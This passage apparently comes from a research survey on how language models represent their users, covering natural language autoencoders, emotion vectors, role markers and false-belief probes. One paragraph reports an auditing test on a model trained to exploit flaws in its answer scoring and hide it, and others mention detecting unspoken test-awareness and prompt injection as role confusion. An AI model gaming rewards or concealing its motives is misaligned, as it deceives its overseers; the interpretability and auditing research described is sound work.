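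There is therefore little evidence that dictionary features represent users, and even less for expertise, distress or purpose than for gender. To show it convincingly, researchers would need to find a feature without looking for it, edit it in ordinary conversations and show that the answers changed as predicted. They would also need to compare the feature with a plain probe trained on the same conversations. There are more general reasons for caution, too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and later moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

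### Concepts learned by predicting text

Huang and colleagues train predictive concept decoders, which learn their dictionary of concepts by predicting text. They split each passage of web text into three consecutive segments. The subject model reads the first two, and the decoder predicts the third using the concepts active in the middle segment. A concept is useful here if it helps predict what comes next, whereas a sparse autoencoder's feature only has to help reconstruct the current activation.

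This training needs no labels, but many concepts can become inactive during it. A second loss is meant to keep them active. Without this loss, the concepts' interpretability and their coverage of the text both levelled off or declined.

The decoder learns to predict what the web page said next, not what the subject model would have written, which is not quite the same as explaining the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues also trained it on the model's own predictions, with slightly worse results. In their gender example, the concepts for men's names came from web text rather than a list of user attributes. But they found the link between these concepts and the user's gender only after training the decoder on questions about users, so although the dictionary was learned without supervision, they used supervision to find information about the user in it.

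### Putting an activation into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of coefficients with a short English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two networks, each adapted from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ in its prompt, in place of a word's vector, and writes a description $z$ in four or five fragments. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. The training objective is to minimise the average reconstruction error, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.

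Unmodified copies of the model could not do this, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Both networks were therefore first trained on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

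In the main phase, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to match the original activation more closely. Since the reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether people can read the description, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start.

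The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations. A system that always returned $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

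Most of the information in the descriptions lies in what the words ordinarily mean. The two networks could have developed a private code that only looked like English, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time.

A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the description contains 70% of what the model encodes about its user. Suppose the user's gender accounts for a thousandth of the variance in the activations. Leaving it out of every description would then lower the score by about 0.001, so training would barely reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar result for the historical period of a text. During training of NLAs for Qwen3-8B, the descriptions first became more informative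 about the period and then less so, even as reconstruction kept improving.

NLAs also have an advantage over decoders that answer questions. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence. That seems right, but the method still depends on human choices. The verbalizer learned what to write about from Claude's descriptions, and about 95% of its training text resembled general pretraining data rather than conversations with an assistant.

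### User traits in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on information they had reason to expect in the activations, including user traits implied by the context, such as gender and occupation. Across five such tests, the descriptions became more informative with training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

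These tests compare stages of training and don't show that NLAs find anything beyond the input's wording. The researchers expect a language model would do well on all five by just reading the full input. The text-reconstruction objection to user-belief decoders therefore also applies to NLAs.

Bazzani and Mossing chose traits that a model is less likely to report when it reads the text. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups and 849 English essays by writers who each had one of nine first languages, and removed any text that stated or directly implied the author's age group or first language. Then they asked Qwen3-8B to identify the trait, using 32 wordings of the question. Qwen sometimes saw the text and sometimes saw only NLA descriptions of its own activations at a few random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost every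 wording.

The result suggests that Qwen's activations hold information about an author that is missing from Qwen's direct answers. However, those answers are a weak baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given the texts, so the wording contains plenty of evidence that Qwen didn't use. A wording floor like Garg's would be a better comparison. The NLA's warm start also complicates the result. Its example descriptions came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to make inferences about authors that Qwen itself doesn't make.

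Age was harder to infer than first language. The NLA's score on age stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and letting the verbalizer read several layers or earlier parts of the text did not help. The researchers suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about an author's age. Opus 4.8 was also much worse at inferring age.

A writer's first language affects which words come next, so representing it can help a model predict the text of a blog or essay. That doesn't show that the model uses the same representation when it responds to a user.

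### English prompts answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a prompt that had produced a Russian answer. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as possibly a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. This idea appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

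They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively, and counted the languages mentioned in the descriptions. In each conversation, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model had written anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not naming languages at random.

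The pattern led the team to suspect that someone had translated Russian prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in Russian. Training on such data would have taught the model to detect subtle signs of a prompt's original language. They later found training data with this fault.

The discovery is good evidence that the descriptions can be useful. The NLA suggested an explanation nobody had asked about, and a search of the training data supported it without relying on the NLA. A question-answering decoder could have found it only if someone had thought to ask about the user's first language.

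The case is weaker evidence that the model had a concept of a Russian user. In the faulty data, the original language of the prompt predicts the language of the answer. The model could have learned to estimate who wrote the prompt and choose a language to suit that person, or it could have learned to detect traces of translation and prepare to write in Russian without representing a person. That preparation would belong to what Viégas and Wattenberg call the System Model, because it concerns what the network is about to write. Counting the names of languages can't distinguish these two explanations, because "Russian" would be present in the activations before the answer began in either case.

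The descriptions referred to the user's first language, which favours the first explanation. But the verbalizer is a language model and can add its own inferences. Given an activation that combined an English prompt with a strong trace of Russian, it might well have written that the user was a Russian speaker because that is the most natural way to connect the two.

Replacing "vodka" also rules out only one cue, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, including any phrasing typical of translated Russian. It would help to know how often the descriptions mention Russian in similar English conversations that the model answered in English.

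An experiment could separate an estimate of the user from a plan for the answer. Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can rewrite a description and use the result for steering. They reconstruct one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, take the difference $\Delta$, and add it to the model's own activation at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

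$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words such as "carrots", and steered the model at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

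For the Russian case, researchers could change only the part of the description about the user's first language and then ask the model where the user should renew a driving licence. The edit might change both the language of the answer and the licensing office if the model had been estimating who the user was, but the office should stay the same if the model had only been preparing to write in Russian. A second check could use a prompt in which an English speaker quotes a translated message from a Russian friend.

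### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. In the rhyming example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. In an example from Bazzani and Mossing, the text was an announcement for a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. Their NLA correctly described a university event promoting Korean language and culture, but placed it first at Berkeley and then at Loyola in Chicago.

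Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions against the original texts. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and even false claims were usually related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. By this standard, repeated references to a user as a student deserve more trust than a single reference to a nursing student in Leeds. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

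Readers can check a description against the transcript when it says that the user mentioned a white jacket, but not when it says that the model took the user for a Russian. Reconstruction error is not a reliable way to check the second claim either. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine an activation associated with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". One description might add that the model is softening bad news, and another that it is estimating the reader's social class. If the added clause barely changes the reconstructed vector, both descriptions receive nearly the same score.

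Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction depends on truth. Deleting individual true claims from descriptions increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. However, deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that reconstruction depends on closeness to the topic instead of truth. Both trends were noisy, and the experiment covered only claims about the input text. It therefore gives little assurance that reconstruction error would reveal a false statement about the user that fits the topic.

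Sparse autoencoders offer a partial check on the NLA's descriptions. Sparse features generally supported the descriptions, but the agreement was hard to measure because the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. This limits what the check can show about users. For example, an active feature for the Russian language would fit "the user's first language is Russian" and "the answer will be in Russian" equally well.

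The extra detail in NLA descriptions can also be an advantage. In one test, automated auditors investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Sparse features revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included some of the habits but never the motive, so a description that omits a user's trait is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the trait.

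Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate statements and penalised inaccurate ones. They had earlier applied a similar penalty throughout training, and the descriptions became vague. But Claude could only check claims against the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed to neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, which would include claims about what the model believes about its user.

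NLAs may also fail to predict how an answer depends on the user. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate 2026 study that tested methods for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other methods that use activations did no better than a method that used only the transcript. A description might therefore correctly state that the model takes its user for a beginner, but not help predict what the model would tell an expert.

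Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any finding with another method. An NLA writes several hundred tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much compute. Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit its models, including to check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, and tools that translate activations into text now support some of the company's production monitoring. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Lindsey judges that such tools are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence.

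## Keeping the user's state apart from the assistant's

The Russian answers from Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it can be hard to distinguish what a model represents about its user from what it is preparing to write. Emotions make a good test case because the user's and the assistant's often differ. A user may be panicking while the assistant prepares a calm reply, and a model with a concept of the user should represent both emotions separately.

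### Building the emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations and dialogue.

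The team averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

which leaves what distinguishes the emotion from the other 170. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of unrelated features of the text. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

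The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed one digit, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even on the cheerful user's own words. This activity reflected the danger of the situation, so a dashboard that displayed it as the user's mood would have been wrong.

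### The user's last word and the assistant's first

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep, to save on a hotel. They measured the emotion vectors' activity at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were barely correlated (0.11). The "loving" vector was more active at the colon in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

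The readings at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply's first 20 tokens better than the readings at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The network therefore does not simply carry the user's emotion over into its answer. But the team chose the eight messages so that the user's and the assistant's emotions would differ, so the correlation of 0.11 does not measure how independent the readings are in ordinary conversations.

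These emotion readings change from one phrase to the next. In sentences about two people with different feelings, the vector for a person's emotion became active again in later layers when the text referred back to that person. This suggests that the network retrieves the emotion when it is relevant.

The team also searched for a lasting record of each speaker's emotion. They trained a probe to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues where speakers expressed, hid or had no occasion to show their feelings. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. However, a preamble to each dialogue had described the emotion, and the probe may have relied on quirks of this data. On ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that any lasting record is either nonlinear or stored in the keys and values,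 where attention can retrieve it.

### Present speaker and other speaker

To find out how the network separates two parties' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each party an emotion independently and at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. This let them compute four vectors for every emotion, one for each combination of who had the emotion (the human or the assistant) and whose tokens it was read on.

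The network used one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The vector for the human's fear on the human's tokens closely matched the vector for the assistant's fear on the assistant's tokens, and the vector for the human's fear on the assistant's tokens matched the one for the assistant's fear on the human's tokens. The two vectors for the human's fear were nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles), but they would have pointed the same way if the network had a single direction for "the user is afraid". The 171 emotions had much the same arrangement in both sets, with similar emotions close together.

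The vectors hardly changed when the team replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the pattern was not specific to chatbots. The network probably learned these representations from the stories and conversations in its training text, before its developers taught it to play an assistant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) later repeated the analysis of how the emotions are arranged but left out the parts that involve the assistant, so it doesn't test the two-speaker result.

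### When the user and the assistant swap moods

In one conversation, a user is afraid of flying and the assistant is calm. In another, the user calmly describes an overnight drive and the assistant is afraid for them. The table shows what the network would encode in each conversation if it tracked roles in the exchange, and if it tracked fixed persons instead.

| Tokens | Tracking roles | Tracking persons |
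|---|---|---|
| Flight, user's message | Speaker afraid, other calm | User afraid, assistant calm |
| Flight, assistant's reply | Speaker calm, other afraid | User afraid, assistant calm |
| Drive, user's message | Speaker calm, other afraid | User calm, assistant afraid |
| Drive, assistant's reply | Speaker afraid, other calm | User calm, assistant afraid |

If the network tracked people, its emotion code would stay the same throughout each conversation. If it tracked roles, the code would switch whenever the speaker changed, and the frightened user's message would share a code with the frightened assistant's reply. The similarities between the four vectors fit the role-tracking prediction.

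The network's activations then represent "the user is afraid" only as a combination of "the speaker is afraid" and "the speaker is the user" or, during the reply, of "the other speaker is afraid" and "the assistant is speaking". A fear probe trained on users' messages should therefore also respond to a frightened assistant, and it would miss the user's fear if read during the reply. The same may not hold for attributes such as age or nationality, which usually stay fixed through a conversation, but nobody has published the same four-way comparison for them.

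The evidence comes only from dialogues with two speakers, so "the other one" was never ambiguous, as it might be when a user describes a quarrel between two friends. The team also looked only for linear directions in averaged activations, and they say they cannot rule out assistant-specific representations that their method missed.

### Steering with the other speaker's emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues added these vectors to Sonnet 4.5's activations while it answered the greeting "Hi, Claude." With the vector for a frightened present speaker, the reply sounded frightened and begged for help. With the vector for a frightened other speaker, the reply began by telling the user "You're safe." The vector for an angry other speaker produced an apology.

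The published examples, one for each of 12 emotions, are uneven. The vector for a calm other speaker led to gossip about people who are "just friends", and the one for a surprised other speaker led the model to introduce itself as a chauffeur at a car dealership. The authors claim only that the model reacts to the other person's emotion "in many cases", which matches the examples.

A steered model might apologise because the vector represents the user's anger or because it represents apologising. The vector for an angry other speaker is an average over the assistant's tokens in dialogues with an angry human. If the assistants in those dialogues tended to sound sorry whatever emotion the researchers had assigned them, the vector could include some of that apologetic tone. The present-speaker vectors closest to it are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". The overlap with "sorry" is modest, though,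 with a cosine similarity of 0.36, where 1 means the same direction. The "sorry" direction therefore accounts for about 13% of the vector's squared length. Asking the steered model how the user feels would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The closest matches for other emotions are also reactions, but not always kind ones. When the other speaker is afraid, the nearest vectors include "valiant" and "vigilant", along with "paranoid" and "afraid" itself. When the other speaker is nervous, the nearest are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated".

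### One speaker's arousal and the other's

The team then looked for a general rule connecting the two sets of vectors. They had Claude rate each emotion from 1 to 7 for valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is), and its ratings agreed closely with published human ratings. For each other-speaker vector, they averaged the ratings of the present-speaker vectors, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Valence showed no meaningful relationship (correlation 0.07). The correlation for arousal was −0.47, so intense emotions in one speaker tended to go with subdued emotions in the other.

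Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may regulate arousal across a conversation, as a person might speak quietly to someone who is shouting. But the correlation describes only the angles between vectors, and it leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The researchers did not make one speaker more agitated and measure whether the other calmed down. The dialogues could also have produced the correlation, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and may have portrayed a pair of emotions more convincingly when the second was a natural reaction to the first. Since Sonnet 4.5 is also the model being studied, even this bias might reflect the reactions it predicts in a conversation.

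### How models represent who is speaking

If the emotion vectors identify only the speaker and the other party, the network needs some other way to tell that the speaker is the user. Chat software supplies one by putting a role marker in front of every message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested what 25 open-weight models do with these markers. They placed the same neutral text in an assistant message, a user message and a system prompt, then compared the activations on the text. For each layer they computed

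$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. A low value means that the assistant version stands apart while the other two lie close together.

By this measure, 13 of the 25 models set the assistant's message apart from the others. In Qwen3.8-27B, $R_A$ was already 0.26 after the first layer, so the user and system versions were about a quarter as far from each other as from the assistant's. These models distinguish the assistant's messages from the rest more clearly than they distinguish the user's from the operator's.

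This mark depends on who holds the assistant's role, while the emotion vectors depend on who is speaking. Together, they would be enough for a model to work out that the user is the one who is frightened, at least when only the user and the assistant are in the conversation. No study has yet shown a model combining them this way.

Some models do use the mark. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Li and colleagues then replaced the values along eight directions in each layer with those from the user version of the same text. In all six models they edited, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less, while the models could still report the last number in the message. Six other models had the mark but did not recognise the assistant's messages, and no model without the mark recognised them. The 12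 models without the mark might still represent the user's role, because the test only measures whether the assistant's role stands out.

The texts in this experiment were deliberately neutral, so the marker was the only clue to the speaker. In real conversations, style is also a clue. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a linear probe can separate model-written news summaries from human-written ones, even very short ones. An earlier study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), found a direction that responds to text with the typical traits of chatbot output. Adding it made the model claim to have written a text, and removing it lowered the probability of that claim from about 50% to under 30%.

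When a text's style conflicts with its role marker, models seem to rely more on the style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes for who is speaking and found that the probes' readings depended more on how a text was written than on its role marker. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that models they had fine-tuned to tell system text from user text often relied on the type of task and on how close the text was to the beginning as cues to role.

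The text a model treats as the user's may therefore differ from the text the user sent. If someone pastes in a cheerful email drafted by a chatbot, the text is marked as the user's but sounds like an assistant. The model could attribute the cheerfulness to the user, to the assistant or to nobody in particular.

A model can even receive information without any sign of whose it is. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of one model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, then let the second copy's attention read the first copy's stored keys and values. When asked which priority it had been given at the start, the second copy named the first copy's in 49% of answers, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the first copy's stored text included that copy's name. Placing the stored text before the second copy's own text, instead of at the same positions, reduced the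 error to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. The error never occurred when the second copy received an ordinary text message signed by the first. Users write in text, so they have some protection against this kind of confusion.

### Writing the user's next turn

Another way to look for a user model is to have the language model write the user's next turn. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had a model answer a question, then inserted the marker that opens a user's turn and had the same model continue. A second language model judged whether the generated turn was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators, who had not seen them, in 90.5% of cases.

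They tested 11 open-weight models: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, and GLM-4.7 from Zhipu AI. The next table gives results for five of them on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The first figure in each pair is the share of genuine follow-ups at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The second is the share at temperature 1, where the model samples each token in proportion to its probability.

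| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Follow-ups, GSM8K | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% → 13.7% | 0.5% → 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% → 7.7% | 13.1% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% → 22.0% | 1.5% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% → 18.0% | 0.5% → 12.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 1.5% → 35.4% |

Larger models solved far more problems but were not reliably better at writing the user's next turn. The increase in genuine follow-ups at temperature 1 shows that several models can write a sensible user turn, though such a turn is seldom their most probable continuation. The two gpt-oss models differed from the others. At temperature 0, they produced genuine follow-ups 17% to 21% of the time on the science questions, but on the mathematics problems the larger one stayed at 0.1% even at temperature 1.

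The failures differed by model family. The Qwen models repeated the user's original question in 79% of cases, the gpt-oss models mostly restated the assistant's answer or kept checking it (70%), and GLM-4.7 often wrote a plan for the assistant's task (43%). The gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7 often kept writing as the assistant despite the marker for the user's turn. Some successes have the same flaw. One gpt-oss continuation that the judge accepted as genuine was private reasoning about whether a molecule is chiral. It built on the conversation, as the definition requires, but did not sound like a user.

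The rates also depend heavily on the setting. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, genuine follow-ups on the mathematics problems rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7, whose user turns now asked for the rest, but stayed at 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Training Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of good assistant behaviour in longer conversations raised its rate on the science questions from 2% to 46%, although the training never rewarded it for writing user turns. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 63% to 40%. Reinforcement learning, a gentler method, raised the rate only to 9% but preserved the accuracy.

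A low rate does not show that a model lacks a user model. Shekkizhar and colleagues stress that they measured behaviour, not internal representations. If a model was trained mostly on single questions and answers, the most likely text after a user marker is a new question, whatever the network encodes about the person who asked the last one. A high rate would not establish a user model either, because the judge did not check whether a follow-up suited the particular person who had started the conversation. One of GLM-4.7's genuine follow-ups complained that a cover letter was still too long, which almost any user might have said.

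Combining this method with the emotion vectors could reveal more. Researchers could steer a model with the vector for fear in the other speaker during the assistant's reply, stop steering, and let the model write the user's next turn. If that turn sounded frightened, it would suggest that the vector had changed the model's picture of the user. If the assistant sounded reassuring but the user's next turn was as relaxed as before, the vector probably affected only how the assistant speaks.

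## What the user knows and believes

A user's beliefs can conflict with what the model would otherwise present as fact. Someone who asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon has a false belief, and a good answer takes account of both the belief and the truth. Most research on how models distinguish belief from truth uses characters in short stories, because researchers can control what each character sees.

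### The false-belief task

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether young children understand that other people can be wrong. In a version written for language models, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and while she is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The model has to say what Noor thinks the pitcher contains.

The correct answer is almond milk if Noor saw the swap and oat milk if she didn't. A model that tracked only what was in the pitcher would answer almond milk both times, so it would fail the second version, in which Noor has a false belief. But a model that always named the first milk would pass that version without tracking anything. A fair test therefore uses both versions and checks how often a model gets both right.

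Correct answers on theory-of-mind tasks are weak evidence by themselves that a model tracks what the characters in a story believe. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that models could fail these tasks after small changes to the story that wouldn't alter a person's answer. Researchers have since looked for the characters' beliefs in the models' activations.

### Probes for a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed each story with a statement, which they labelled true or false once from Noor's viewpoint and once from that of an observer who knows everything in the story.

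| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | For the observer | For Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | False |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | True |

They studied Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head. Heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and each brings in different information from earlier tokens. Probes on many heads outside the first layers predicted the observer's label accurately. Most probes did no better than chance on Noor's label, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads carried information about both labels, so a single probe could distinguish the four rows of the table fairly well.

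Wording is a much weaker clue here than in the role-played conversations used to train user probes. Each statement is true for Noor in one version and false in the other, and "does not see" appears equally often with true and false statements. A classifier that only adds up evidence from separate words should score close to 50%, although Zhu and colleagues didn't report this baseline. Scoring higher requires the network to combine what Noor saw with the content of the statement.

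To test whether the models use these belief representations, Zhu and colleagues steered the attention heads with the most accurate probes while Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, answered two-option questions about the characters' beliefs. The joint direction in the table below comes from the four-way probe and points towards statements that are true for the character but false for the observer.

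| Steering | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both right | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "true for the observer" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
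| Joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Without steering, Mistral usually gave the actual state of affairs even when the character couldn't know it. Steering along the joint direction doubled its accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions. DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed, so steering seems mainly to have made it give the out-of-date answer more often, whether or not the character had seen the change.

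*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar attention heads in models that process video as well as text.

### Effects of model size and prompt wording

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to the residual streams of 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Even on the smallest model, probes reached 95% accuracy on the observer's label. Both teams treat this label as the model's own belief, but such a small model may just be matching the statement to the last contents mentioned.

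The character's label was harder to predict, and accuracy generally rose with model size. It was about 60% for Pythia-12B and 80% for Llama-2-13B, which had trained on nearly seven times as much text. Training models to chat improved accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but made little difference at 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the original probes weren't merely memorising examples. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) also found that models answer false-belief questions better than chance only if they are large enough and have trained enough, and that this ability appears relatively late in pretraining.

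Bortoletto and colleagues found that the probes generally predicted the character's label less accurately when the prompt included ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. Accuracy also generally fell when the prompt specified that the original statement referred to the end of the story, though this should have made the task clearer. Stating the character's initial belief outright raised accuracy. Accuracy on the observer's label stayed at about 95% or above throughout. Real conversations contain far more irrelevant material than ten random tokens, so a probe for a user's beliefs could be less reliable than these figures suggest.

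The team also steered the models with the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 47% to 91%. Accuracy improved on both true and false beliefs, so the model wasn't just favouring the older state of affairs. But a vector built this way may encode correctness in general, which could explain why it also improved answers to control stories in which nothing relevant changed.

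### How a model looks up a character's belief

These probes show that a belief can be read from the activations, but they don't show how the network computes it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this computation as a model processes stories with two characters and two containers. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes the rule that characters know only what they do or observe, and an instruction to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

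When the question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the answer in four steps:

1. **Tagging.** In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for Bob and the bottle carry tags meaning "first character" and "first object", while those for Carla and the cup carry "second character" and "second object". These tags, called ordering IDs, depend on the order of appearance and not on the names.
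2. **Binding.** In layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" holds copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle, along with its own tag, "first drink". The token "coffee" holds the tags for Carla and the cup, along with "second drink".
3. **Retrieving the drink's tag.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and copies of their tags reach the final token by layer 34. Attention matches them to the copies at "beer" and brings back the tag "first drink".
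4. **Retrieving the word.** The final token carries "first drink" in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this tag to find "beer" again and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It relies on the way attention scores earlier tokens. The weight that the final token $t$ gives to an earlier token $s$ is

$$w_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

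where $q_t$ and $k_s$ are vectors computed from the two tokens' activations and $d$ is their length. Matching tags make the product $q_t \cdot k_s$ large, so most of the information comes from the matching token. This arrangement suits a network that reads a story before it knows the question, because it can leave tags next to anything it might need later.

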